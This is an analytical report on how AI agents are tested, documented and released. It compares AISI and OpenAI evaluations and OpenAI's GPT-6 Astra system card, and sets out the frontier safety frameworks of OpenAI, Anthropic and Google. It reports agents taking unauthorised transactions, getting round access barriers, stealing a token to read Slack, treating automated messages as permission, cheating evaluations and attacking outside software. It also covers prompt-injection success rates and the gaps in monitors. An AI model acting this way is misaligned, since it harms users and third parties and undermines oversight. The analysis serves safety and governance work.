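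OpenAI's test put the two models in the opposite order. It measured whether a model facing a hard or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. OpenAI reports that, without production safeguards, Sol did so in 48% of cases and Astra in 0%. Both tests' results may be correct, since the scenarios differed. But a builder that had seen only OpenAI's figures would have concluded that Astra, the newer model, was safer to leave unattended. Six days after Astra's release, OpenAI added a caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

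Looking harder for dangerous capabilities also creates dangers. In July 2026, AISI was running a routine comparison of two test networks, covering seven models and 122 runs, when it found that some agents had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. More realistic tests need stronger containment, which makes some of the most informative ones too expensive for a small company.

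### How a test score differs from real help

The strongest evidence that a benchmark score can overstate a danger comes from biology. By mid-2025, leading models outperformed experts on benchmarks of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such models would help beginners do hands-on laboratory work.

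The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without language models. The other 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. Over eight weeks and 39 sessions, everyone worked alone on five tasks that together resembled the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers did not tell participants which methods or materials to use. The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks.

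Four people with models did so (5.2%), against five without (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The group with models did better at growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded against 55.3%, but that result narrowly missed statistical significance. They also got further through the procedures, with higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 monitored steps. In an analysis devised after seeing the data, Hong and colleagues estimated that models made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so models could have hindered people slightly or helped them a lot.

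So few people finished that the trial could have missed a modest effect on the main measure, but its results make a very large effect unlikely for beginners using those models. Participants often failed to get accurate answers for the more specialised steps, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Benchmark questions don't test most of these difficulties, because they come with the problem already defined and require no manual skill.

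The trial used models from mid-2025, which their makers have since replaced several times. A developer releasing a model in late 2026 could not cite the trial as evidence that its own model gives little help. It would need a newer trial, or some reason to think the gap between scores and practical help has stayed the same. The trial also did not include trained biologists, who might get more help from the same answers.

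The gap should be narrower for hacking agents. In the laboratory, a person had to understand the model's advice and carry it out, whereas an agent with the right tools can act on a computer system directly. Zero Energy differs from a real company's network, but the model's result there didn't depend on a beginner following its advice. A developer therefore has less reason to discount a high score in hacking than one in biology.

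Trials with people are also too slow to run before every release, since one can take eight weeks, plus months of preparation and analysis. The practical approach is probably to test several companies' models at once, as Hong and colleagues did with three, and for individual developers to use cheaper tests between trials, checking those tests against the latest trial.

### When not looking saves money

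If developers owe precautions only for dangers they have found, they can avoid paying for precautions by not looking. Suppose, using invented figures, that there is a one-in-five chance that a new model has a dangerous hacking ability. A thorough evaluation costs $2 million and would certainly find the ability if it exists. Precautions would then cost $30 million and prevent $100 million of harm to other people.

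A developer that runs the evaluation expects to spend $8 million, of which $2 million is for the tests and $6 million is one-fifth of the cost of precautions. If it skips the tests, it spends nothing but leaves other people with an expected loss of $20 million. Testing is worthwhile for everyone taken together, but under this rule the developer does better without it.

A weak evaluation is nearly as profitable for the developer as no evaluation. If an evaluation costs $200,000 and misses the ability nine times out of ten, the developer's expected spending is only $800,000, and it can truthfully say that it tested the model. Even an honest developer may test weakly by stopping at the first score below its threshold, as one might have stopped at Astra's 62.7% without trying another harness.

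Developers have some reasons to look anyway. Security firms will pay for a model that finds flaws in software, so a developer wants to measure that ability, and OpenAI itself announced Astra's critical rating. Developers are more tempted not to look for traits that no customer wants, such as a tendency to exceed instructions, and when they have less of a reputation to lose.

Constructive knowledge, which negligence law already uses, is meant to remove this advantage. In the example, suppose the people harmed have a chance *p* of recovering their full losses. On average, skipping the evaluation then costs the developer $20 million × *p*, and the weak evaluation costs $800,000 plus $18 million × *p*. The thorough evaluation is cheaper than either when *p* is above 0.4. In practice *p* may well be below 0.4, because people harmed by an agent may not know which model it used and may be unable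 to pay for experts.

After a harm, a court would have to decide what a careful tester would have found beforehand. Even specialists misjudge what models can do. AISI, for example, wrongly predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy. The Frontier Model Forum's *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* calls the science of measuring AI safety relatively immature, so a defendant could readily argue that nobody could have known. It would be harder for a developer to argue that it lacked the staff to test, because the Berkeley standard by Barrett and colleagues also makes an organisation responsible for tasks it has the "opportunity to develop capability" for, and includes red-teaming in the minimum.

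A testing requirement applies before anyone is harmed, and EU law already imposes one for the most capable models. The hard part is defining the test. A law that named a particular benchmark would soon be out of date, and developers could satisfy it with a simple scaffold and a small budget. A better law would require developers to test with safeguards off, more than one scaffold, and a budget large enough that results level off, and to keep records that let a regulator check this. It would still miss dangers nobody had thought to test for.

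Outside evaluators lose nothing from a bad result, because they do not have to pay for the precautions. They can also find things a developer's own tests do not, as the opposite rankings from AISI and OpenAI show. Government evaluators can draw on national-security information, an advantage AISI pointed out in 2024. They can examine foreign models too. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by the British and American institutes, examined a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

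But evaluators rely on the developer for access that ordinary customers do not get. AISI's test of Astra, for example, needed a version without cyber safeguards and with the model's full working visible. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the company's agreements with both institutes as voluntary, so a developer could presumably refuse or offer less access. A private testing company may also hope to be hired again. Evaluators' results also need checking, because an agent can cheat by getting a result in a way the testers did not intend. AISI has found such cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

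There are too few outside evaluators to examine every model, so they should concentrate on those near or above a threshold for dangerous capabilities. The developer should not be able to withdraw their access when it dislikes the results. A legal minimum of testing would cover other capable models. The law would still need constructive knowledge to deal with a developer that met the minimum using tests it had good reason to think were too weak.

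### Tests that only the agent builder can run

The developer cannot test agents that do not exist yet. When builders use a model through an API, the Berkeley standard's rule about information and ability implies roughly the following division.

| What needs testing | Who can test it |
|---|---|
| Dangerous abilities with safeguards off | The developer, or an evaluator to which it gives access |
| General tendency to exceed instructions | The developer, on several common scaffolds |
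| The agent's own tools, add-ons, standing instructions and automatic replies | The agent builder |
| What the agent can reach with its real credentials and permissions | The deployer, with the builder's help |

If the weights are public, a builder with the money and expertise can download them and run the developer's tests itself.

AISI's work on Astra contains an example of something only a builder would find. In the ten most provocative scenarios, the agent asked for permission to do something specific in 82% of runs. No person was there to answer, so the scaffold always sent the same automatic message, telling the agent to proceed using its best judgement. In 44% of runs the agent treated this as permission, sometimes after noting that the message was probably automatic. Souly and colleagues say such messages are standard in scaffolds for testing agents. A builder whose agent runs overnight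 may well have written something similar, and the developer cannot know what it says. The builder can change the message to a refusal and rerun the test in an afternoon.

Some weaknesses appear only when a model is combined with the software around it. In July 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) examined ChatGPT Agent, a finished agent that OpenAI had built on its own model. CAISI found two security flaws in the software and at first thought they were useless to an attacker. It then discovered that an attacker who combined them with a way of misleading the agent could control the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate its user on other websites. The attack worked about half the time. A test of the model alone would have missed the software flaws, and an ordinary security review might have dismissed them as harmless. OpenAI was both developer and builder,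 so it could fix everything itself. When the two are separate firms, the builder is responsible for testing the combination.

What an agent can do also depends on where it runs. In April 2026 AISI reported that it had run OpenClaw, the scaffold from the gym case, in a sealed-off part of its own research platform. Despite the precautions, the agent identified AISI by name, worked out who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. No developer could have predicted this from the model alone, because the clues were in AISI's own systems.

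In the gym case, the useful test would have checked whether the agent changes a stranger's booking when a website allows it. Anthropic could test for that tendency across many imitation websites. Steinberger could have run the test with his scaffold's default settings. Bird, a private user, could hardly have been expected to test anything. A company that deploys an agent for its customers has less excuse for not testing. It may not be able to test whether a model can help with biological weapons, but it can run the agent on a copy of its own systems, with dummy accounts, before giving it real credentials.

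## What should a developer tell the firms that build on its model?

A builder can test its own agent properly only if it knows what to look for. Sachin Panicker, chief AI officer at Fulcrum Digital, which builds on models it does not control, told Business Standard that a company's governance of AI is only as strong as its supplier's transparency. Annex XII of the EU's AI Act already lists some information that developers must pass on, and a developer that keeps quiet may face claims for failure to warn. But a developer could provide everything on a legal list without making clear to a builder how to set up its agent.

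### What a builder needs to know

Besides reporting risks to downstream firms, developers should record which precautions they considered and why they chose the ones they did, according to the Berkeley standard by Barrett and colleagues. For a builder of agents, useful documentation would cover at least the following:

- the dangerous capabilities the developer found, including any that seem to have nothing to do with the builder's product
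- the test conditions, such as the scaffold, tools, budget, number of attempts and safeguards, so that the builder can tell whether its own agent is stronger than the one in the test
- unauthorised actions that the model took as an agent, and how often
- which safeguards operate under which form of access
- lawful uses for which the model is unsuitable
- recommended permissions, meaning which credentials to give the agent and which actions a person should approve
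- changes in any of these between versions

Scores in mathematics or medicine may help a builder choose a model, but they rarely affect what a careful builder lets its agent do.

### The GPT-6 Astra card, item by item

OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra is a good one to check against this list because the model has a critical hacking ability and OpenAI sells it for agent work. A system card is a public report, and developers usually put settings and code examples in separate technical documentation for customers. Builders have to look elsewhere for anything missing from the card, but OpenAI may still provide it. The table covers the main card but not its appendices on other products.

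| What the builder needs | In the card? | What OpenAI provides |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | Present | Ratings of Critical for hacking, High for biology and chemistry, and below High for automating AI research |
| Test conditions | Present but uneven | Full set-up for the main hacking tests, less for some others |
| Unauthorised actions | Present | Rates by type of action, with examples |
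| Safeguards by form of access | Mostly present | Coverage of OpenAI's own products and two APIs, but not of cloud resellers |
| Unsuitable uses | Mostly missing | A ban on malicious use, but no list of lawful jobs to avoid |
| Recommended permissions | Vague | A policy of asking the user first, without its text |
| Changes between versions | Partly present | Comparisons with the previous model and a log of changes to the card |

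OpenAI describes the hacking tests in enough detail for a builder to compare them with its own set-up. In one, experts gave Astra a browser's source code, the ordinary scaffold of OpenAI's coding agent Codex, web access and up to 64 subordinate agents, but no hints. Astra took 29 hours to produce a working attack on a version of the browser that lacked some of the usual defences, and another 12 hours to adapt it to the official release. In separate tests by the security company Irregular, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, against 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but did not succeed against any fully hardened target. This limit should not much reassure a builder whose agent will mostly visit ordinary websites, which are easier to attack than a browser.

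The number of attempts also matters, as the card's results on prompt injection show. In a prompt injection, a stranger hides instructions in a web page or message, hoping the agent will follow them. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra resisted 99.79% of the time. In tests by the company Gray Swan, attackers who had 15 attempts at each scenario succeeded at least once in an estimated 8.5% of cases. The attacks differed, but the extra attempts explain part of the gap. If attempts were independent, a failure rate of 0.21% per attempt would give an attacker about a 3% chance of succeeding at least once in 15. An agent that reads web pages all day may face far more attempts, so a builder should ask for attackers' success rate over many attempts.

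### What Astra did without permission

The most useful part of the card for a builder concerns unauthorised actions. OpenAI put its models into simulated workplaces with email, browsers and sales software, gave them ambiguous instructions and counted the harmful outcomes. Every task could be completed safely. Astra made unauthorised transactions at a rate of 6.8%, and Sol at 38.0%. When OpenAI added a policy that told the models when to stop and ask the user, Astra's rate fell to 4.3% and Sol's to 7.4%. The policy did not reduce Astra's data leaks, which occurred at a rate of 4.3% without it and 4.5% with it.

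Another test resembles the gym case. It began just after a model had hit a barrier, such as an access-denied error. Astra tried to get around the barrier in 19% of runs, compared with 64% for Sol at the highest reasoning setting. Most of the situations were low-stakes, and OpenAI had switched off system-level safeguards that would probably have stopped some of the attempts.

OpenAI designed the workplace tests to provoke mistakes, so they probably overstate how often mistakes happen in ordinary use. For a more typical sample, OpenAI gave Astra 54,218 coding tasks from its employees' past work, with simulated tools. An automatic monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times, or about once in 1,600 tasks. In one case, the user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and Astra took a secret token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages.

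That rate may be too low. The monitor relied on Astra's written reasoning, and OpenAI found in other tests that Astra's reasoning reveals less about its misconduct than Sol's does. OpenAI also cautions that outside use differs from its employees' work. A booking company therefore has one rate from deliberately difficult tests and another from use by OpenAI's programmers, and has to guess what rate its own customers will see.

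### Safeguards, permissions and versions

A builder could easily misunderstand which safeguards it is getting. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the short version that most people will read, describes monitoring for misaligned behaviour as covering all outside use of Astra with tools, but the card gives exceptions. In Codex, ChatGPT and the Responses API (the newer of the two programming interfaces the card discusses), a monitor reads the agent's reasoning and actions and can pause or end a conversation. However, if a builder's requests to the Responses API use neither a lasting record of the model's reasoning nor a connection that stays open, the monitor can send alerts but can't link the requests or pause the agent.

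OpenAI doesn't apply this monitor to Astra in its older interface, Chat Completions, because, it says, the model can't reason and use tools there at the same time. The card leaves unclear whether an agent could still use tools there without reasoning. Separate filters for hacking and biological weapons cover all conversations, but they wouldn't normally catch an agent that cancels a stranger's reservation.

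The monitor also works alongside the agent, so OpenAI warns that harmful actions can happen before it steps in. A builder that read only the overview might rely on the monitor to prevent a booking from being cancelled, but cancelling takes a single request, and the monitor could only report it afterwards. The card's account of monitoring doesn't mention cloud resellers, so a builder that used one would have to ask the reseller what monitoring applies.

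Builders can keep track of safeguards more easily when each set has its own name. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers one model in two configurations. Fable has extra safeguards in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, and a builder can tell from the name which version it has.

OpenAI says its policy makes the model ask before making purchases or sending certain messages, and that this is the default for users. But it doesn't publish the policy, and a builder that writes its own standing instructions can't tell from the card whether the policy applies automatically. OpenAI's own products also include standing instructions meant to stop the model from falsely reporting that it has done something. OpenAI left these instructions out of its deception tests and doesn't give builders the wording. It could publish both the policy and the instructions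 in about a page of text.

The card would also be more useful if OpenAI used its results to say which uses are unsuitable. A 4.3% rate of unauthorised transactions in difficult conditions is a good reason not to let an agent spend money unattended, but builders have to work that out themselves.

Panicker worries most about an update that changes a running agent's behaviour without anyone noticing. OpenAI compares Astra with Sol throughout the card and reports some ways in which Astra did worse. For example, Astra went looking for credentials more often than Sol did, which matters to a builder whose agent runs where passwords are stored. OpenAI gives this finding one sentence in the card and omits it from the overview, which reports only that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

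The log at the top of the card records changes to the document, such as corrected health scores, rather than changes to the model. Documentation can also fall behind. OpenAI reports in the card AISI's finding that Astra attacked outsiders' software in 60 of 499 simulated runs (12%), and in 2 of 500 when the instructions more explicitly ruled out internet access. The rates in AISI's paper are much higher, both with and without a warning about scope. The difference may come from the scenarios or from what counted as an attack. As of 29 September, the log showed no revision to the figures, so a builder that read only the card would probably have overestimated how well an instruction prevents such attacks.

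Even the results of a single test can vary between documents. OpenAI's launch post gives 48% as the rate at which Sol went beyond its authorised target. The card gives 55.4% at the highest reasoning setting, and an appendix gives 59.6% on a slightly updated test. Each figure may be correct for its own conditions, so a builder comparing models needs the test version and reasoning setting beside every figure.

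### Measuring disclosure across the industry

The best-known measure of openness among developers is a yearly index from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) and its partners. It scores companies out of 100, with one point for each indicator they satisfy. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that ten developers averaged 37 points in October 2023. The December 2025 edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), covered 13 companies. Seven of them, including Google, OpenAI and Meta, submitted reports about their own models, and the researchers wrote the reports for the other six, including Anthropic (Stanford CRFM, *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers*, 2025).

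The average score fell to 40 points in that edition, with IBM first and xAI and Midjourney last, according to aicatnews' *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*. Part of the fall may come from stricter marking. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) says that the researchers added indicators and made several existing ones harder to meet. For the same reason, the rise in the average from 37 in 2023 to 40 in 2025 doesn't show that developers became slightly more open.

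The index is a weak guide to what developers tell builders. It measures public disclosure, so a developer that briefs its customers well in private gets no credit for it. It also covers many subjects. One indicator in the first edition covered the wages of the people who prepare training data, which the public may fairly ask about but which doesn't help anyone set an agent's permissions. The models it scores also date quickly. The 2025 edition scored OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4, and both companies have since released several newer models.

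The AI Agent Index, a separate academic project, documents finished agents, so it is a better guide to what builders tell their customers than to what developers tell builders. A more direct measure would be to give engineers a developer's documents, ask each to configure an agent, and count how many restrict the right permissions.

### How chemical suppliers describe hazards

The chemical industry has long had to pass this kind of information along a chain of firms. The main EU law, REACH (Registration, Evaluation, Authorisation and Restriction of Chemicals), took effect in 2007. Under it, anyone who supplies a hazardous substance to another business must provide a safety data sheet with 16 sections, on topics such as hazards, first aid, storage, protective equipment and disposal.

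A company that makes or imports at least 10 tonnes of a substance a year must also assess its safety. If the substance is hazardous, the company writes exposure scenarios, REACH's term for descriptions of the conditions under which each use is safe, and attaches the relevant ones to the data sheet. A scenario for a solvent might allow workers to clean metal with it for four hours a day if they wear gloves and use an extractor fan.

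For many hazards, the assessor divides the expected exposure by the highest level considered safe. A ratio below 1 means the conditions control the risk adequately. If workers would breathe air containing 40 milligrams of solvent per cubic metre and the safe level is 100, the ratio is 0.4. If they sprayed the solvent in a closed room and the concentration reached 250, the ratio would be 2.5, so the supplier would have to require better ventilation or advise against that use.

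The firm that buys the solvent must also check whether the scenario covers its own use. If not, it can change how it uses the solvent, find another product, or ask the supplier to add the use. It can usually make its own safety assessment instead. It must also tell the supplier if it learns of a new hazard or has reason to think that the recommended precautions are unsuitable. The supplier must revise the sheet without delay when important new information appears, and send the revision to every business it has supplied in the past 12 months.

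Most of this would suit AI agents. A developer knows its model and a builder knows its tools, much as the supplier knows the hazard and the buyer knows the conditions of use. The duty to check whether a use is covered would be especially valuable. OpenAI could publish scenarios for, say, an agent that edits code in a sealed test environment and one that makes purchases with approval. A builder that wanted its agent to make purchases without approval would then know that this use fell outside the tested conditions and that it needed to run its own tests.

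The comparison is weaker on measurement. A solvent has the same properties in every factory, and laboratories can test them by standard methods, but a model's abilities depend on the scaffold, as Astra's scores on two harnesses showed. A developer can also change a hosted model overnight. There is no known level of permissions that is safe to give an agent. A builder can't predict unauthorised purchases by multiplying Astra's 4.3% rate by its own number of bookings, because OpenAI chose unusually difficult tasks. In a scenario for an agent, the developer can describe what it tested and recommend precautions, but it can't guarantee that the use is safe.

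Data sheets can also become a formality. In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) describe research on Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, where formal compliance concealed a habit of overlooking uncomfortable knowledge. They prefer the approach used for aviation software, where the DO-178C standard requires documentation throughout a program's life and regulators audit it. They argue that such documentation has helped aviation to innovate by reducing uncertainty about liability, although they do not measure the effect. Auditing every scenario for every model would be slow, but spot checks on the most dangerous models would probably be enough to discourage developers from reusing last year's sheet without updating it.

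### When disclosure helps an attacker

Disclosing a model's safety gaps can make the model more dangerous. OpenAI's list of interfaces without full monitoring helps honest builders choose the right one, but criminals can also use it to decide which one to try. Publishing the list was still the right decision, because criminals can find such gaps by experiment and have good reason to, while an honest builder such as a booking company would probably never look for them.

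A developer has less reason to share a working method of defeating safeguards, because a builder rarely needs the method itself. The builder needs to know, for example, that instructions hidden in a calendar invitation can mislead the agent, and that it should require approval before the agent acts on one. The exact wording of a successful attack would be of little use to most builders but very useful to an attacker.

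Tiered disclosure gives some readers more detail than others. Barrett and colleagues accept that developers may leave security weaknesses out of public documents, especially if auditors or industry bodies that share security information can see them. OpenAI already does something similar. The safeguards section of the card is a public summary of an internal report, which OpenAI says includes details that could help attackers. OpenAI also showed its biological threat scenarios to selected outsiders and let four private testing companies see which layer of its safeguards had blocked each attack.

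Builders need their own tier of access to information about the model. Everyone should be able to see the capability ratings, the rates of unauthorised action and the coverage of safeguards. Builders whose identity the developer has checked could also get examples of tasks in which the model went too far, and early warning of weaknesses the developer has not yet fixed. Only evaluators and regulators would see working attacks and the exact filter settings.

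The middle tier would leak, because a popular model may have many thousands of builders and a determined attacker could set up a company and apply. Developers should therefore assume that anything they send to builders will eventually become public, and use the tier mainly to gain time for repairs. Small builders could also lose out if the identity check is slow or expensive. The greater danger is that a developer uses security as an excuse to hide embarrassing results, so someone outside the developer, such as a regulator or an auditor, should be able to see what it withheld and challenge the decision.

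### A sample notice for a booking agent

Long documents are hard for a small builder to use. The system card for Claude Opus 4.5 is 150 pages long, according to dave.engineer's *Surprises hidden in the Claude Opus 4.5 System Card* (2025). The post also quotes an example from Anthropic's announcement that any booking company would want to know about. In a benchmark test, the model was supposed to refuse to change a cheap airline ticket because the airline didn't allow changes. Opus 4.5 instead upgraded the ticket to a better cabin, which made changes possible, and then changed the flights. Anthropic called the solution legitimate, but an employer paying for the upgrade might disagree, even if the traveller didn't.

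A one-page notice could tell a builder what to do about such behaviour. The draft below is an example that OpenAI has not issued, but its test results and monitoring details come from OpenAI's card for Astra.

| Heading | Notice to builders |
|---|---|
| Model and use | GPT-6 Astra, through the Responses API, in an agent that makes, changes and cancels bookings for a customer who has asked it to. |
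| Hazards | The model can find and exploit security flaws in websites. In difficult tests, it made unauthorised transactions at a rate of 4.3% even with instructions to ask first. In other tests, it tried to get round a barrier in 19% of runs. |
| Permissions | Give the agent access to the customer's own account only, never to staff or administrator accounts. Set a spending limit outside the model. |
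| Approval | Require the customer's approval for every payment, change and cancellation, and for any paid upgrade used to get round a seller's rule. If nobody answers, the agent must stop. |
| Not covered | Unattended purchases, and any system in which the agent's login can alter other people's bookings. |
| Monitoring | Keep a lasting record of the model's reasoning or an open connection; otherwise the monitor cannot pause the agent. It may act too late to prevent a single cancellation. |
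| Test before launch | On a copy of the booking system, create two dummy customers, fill a class and remove the check on who owns a booking. Ask the agent to get the second customer a place. It fails if it changes the first customer's booking. |
| Reports and updates | Report any change to a stranger's booking within one working day. Repeat the test whenever the model, tools or standing instructions change. |

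The spending limit and the approval step belong in the scaffold, where the model's reasoning can't override them. The test takes little time and checks for what reportedly happened in Melbourne. A developer could go further and supply the notice's recommendations as default settings, so that a builder would have to switch off the approval step deliberately. Bird probably wouldn't have read a notice, but he might well have left sensible defaults in place.

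## When should a developer withhold, restrict or stage a release?

A warning may not prevent harm, because builders may ignore it and criminals may learn from it. If a model is dangerous enough, the developer has to decide who gets access to it. The developer can withhold the model from everyone outside the company, restrict it or its riskiest functions to users it has checked, or stage the release by starting with a small group and adding others as evidence comes in.

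A developer should withhold a model that often exceeds its instructions until it has fixed the problem. Checking customers does little good in this case, because the model will cause trouble for honest builders too. Restriction suits a model that is good at hacking, because security staff need that ability as much as criminals do, and restricting access at least tries to separate the two groups. Staging makes most sense when test results look acceptable but the developer doubts that the tests cover what customers will do.

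### From a test result to a decision

Developers set out in their safety frameworks how they make this choice. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1 of April, gives the steps in the most detail. Google first defines "critical capability levels" at which a model could cause severe harm if nobody took precautions. A model reaches the level for hacking if it helps enough with high-impact attacks to add harm on a severe scale. The decision then goes roughly as follows:

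1. Before the first outside release of a new leading model, Google runs early-warning tests. It tries to use suitable scaffolds, so that the results cover the agents other people are likely to build.
2. If the results pass an alert threshold, which Google sets to give notice before a model reaches the critical level, specialists assess how close the model is and plan a response.
3. Google develops safeguards, such as refusal training, monitoring and account checks, and tests how easily people can get round them.
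4. It estimates the remaining risk. For a model at the critical level it also writes a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that the release is safe enough.
5. A group inside Google decides whether to accept the remaining risk, and the release goes ahead only if it does.

After a bad test result, Google can therefore still release the model, but it must first do more work and produce more evidence. The outcome depends on whether Google judges that the scores mean the model has reached the level, and whether it judges that the safeguards reduce the risk enough. Google gives no numerical threshold for either judgment and acknowledges that its assessments often involve "some level of subjective analysis".

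Google may also skip the full assessment for a low-risk release, such as one to a few trusted testers, so a builder with early access could be working with a model that Google has not fully assessed. Google repeats the assessment for a later version only if that version is meaningfully more capable and the gain could undermine Google's earlier reasons for accepting the risk.

### Three companies' rules

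OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains the two capability thresholds in its April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*. A capability is High if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical if it could open up unprecedented ones. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a model with a High capability. If the capability is Critical, OpenAI also needs safeguards during development, because a model that can break into well-defended systems is dangerous even before release.

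Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting this document, but the 2025 version appears to be the latest published. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a post of 18 November, describes some of the newer practice. OpenAI now writes safety cases, and it reviews a model's safety before the model moves from research to use by its own staff, and again before it goes to customers.

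Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, July 2026) has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems that people rely on heavily, and automated research, but none for hacking.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold for hacking | High and Critical | None | One critical level |
| Other thresholds | Biology and chemistry; automated AI research | Chemical and biological weapons; sabotage; automated research | Weapons of mass destruction; manipulation; stealth; automated AI research |
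| Required for release | Safeguards that sufficiently reduce severe risk | Filters and access controls against weapons; a published account of the risks | Tested safeguards, and a safety case at a critical level |
| Who decides | Company leaders, on the advice of an internal safety group | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | An unnamed "appropriate governance function" |
| Room for exceptions | Lower requirements if a rival releases a risky model without comparable safeguards | Release despite high risk, if rivals' models make the added risk small | Weaker safeguards if rivals' models are as capable and less protected |

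At all three companies, the people who decide on a release work for the firm that will earn money from it. Anthropic has the strongest internal check. If an argument about rivals' models plays a major role in the decision, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the directors, must approve it. OpenAI's safety group advises, but leaders can overrule it. In November OpenAI wrote only that the group "may" review its determinations, with a board committee overseeing them. Google describes its governance in one paragraph. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the framework, calls that section thin and criticises the company for relying on internal judgment with little accountability to outsiders.

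To use its exception, OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully raise the overall risk. It would also have to keep its safeguards stricter than the rival's. Google simply counts rivals' models among the factors it considers, which makes its exception easier to use and harder for an outsider to notice.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

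Anthropic used to promise more. It presented its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless its protections kept the risk acceptable. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute, notes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic had committed to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

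Anthropic (2026) replaced that pledge with Version 3.0, announced on 24 February. The company now separates what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it does not promise to follow the recommendations unilaterally. It still commits to delay in two situations, but only for "highly capable" models, meaning those that could replace all of its research staff at a competitive cost or have probably helped to double the pace of AI progress.

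Anthropic will delay in two situations. In the first, it has or will soon have a model that could cause a catastrophe, and it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has good protections, and it will delay until its own are at least as good.

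Neither promise applies if a careless rival is close behind, or if Anthropic can't tell how close its rivals are. It probably can't tell usually, since companies keep their unreleased models secret. The promises also don't cover a model whose only exceptional danger is hacking.

Anthropic's reason is that if careful developers stop while others carry on, the least careful will set the pace, and the careful ones will no longer be able to do safety research on leading models. It concedes in the same document that this has not yet happened, so it gave up a definite promise because of a problem it expected to have. The best defence of the change is that a promise the company didn't expect to keep would have misled anyone who relied on it. Anthropic has also committed to publishing regular risk reports, in which it must admit when a model poses significant risks in absolute terms, even if the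 model adds little to the risk from rivals' models.

Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit. Any company has that freedom, and builders and the public can't hold Anthropic to it. METR's comparison of company frameworks lists conditions for halting development as a common element, but it predates Anthropic's rewrite of its framework and now overstates Anthropic's commitment on that point.

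### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability, only to selected organisations, mainly for defensive security work. AISI had not found the limit of that ability in its tests. Other agent builders had to keep using Anthropic's existing models.

Anthropic's policy had no threshold for hacking, so it did not require the restriction. Anthropic deserves some credit for restricting the model anyway. But no one could have predicted the decision from the policy, and Anthropic could have reversed it the next day without breaking a published rule.

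Anthropic's reporting duties also don't clearly cover models that only chosen partners can use. The company promises a risk analysis when it publicly deploys a significantly more capable model, and another within 30 days of finding that a model in internal use poses much greater risks of certain kinds. The partners also build and deploy agents, and they would want the analysis at least as much as the public does.

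### One model, sold as Fable and Mythos

With Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic restricted certain uses of a model rather than the model itself. A company building booking agents loses very little by using Fable, the version with extra safeguards, while a security company that needs the blocked functions has to qualify for Mythos. This fits Anthropic's policy, which lets trusted users be exempted from its filters.

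For most builders this is much better than no access, but it relies heavily on the filters, because anyone who defeats Fable's extra safeguards effectively has Mythos. Anthropic promises to keep its filters at least as robust as the first version of the classifiers it built to block help with weapons, and to pay outsiders who find ways round them. AISI's automated technique for defeating safeguards is a reason to doubt that any filter will hold indefinitely. Builders should treat Fable as a model that still has a dangerous ability, restricted by filters, and set permissions accordingly.

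### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI took 27 days to go from suspecting that Astra was Critical to releasing it. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out a Critical hacking ability. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) linked the company's slower pace to that finding and to a July incident in which another unreleased OpenAI model had breached Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September and released Astra two days later.

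The quick release was consistent with the framework, because a Critical rating triggers more safeguards but does not forbid a sale. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) mentions stricter isolation, encryption of checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) and monitoring. Isolation and encryption mainly stop the model from escaping OpenAI's systems and thieves from breaking into them. A builder's customers depend more on the monitoring and on the model's refusals.

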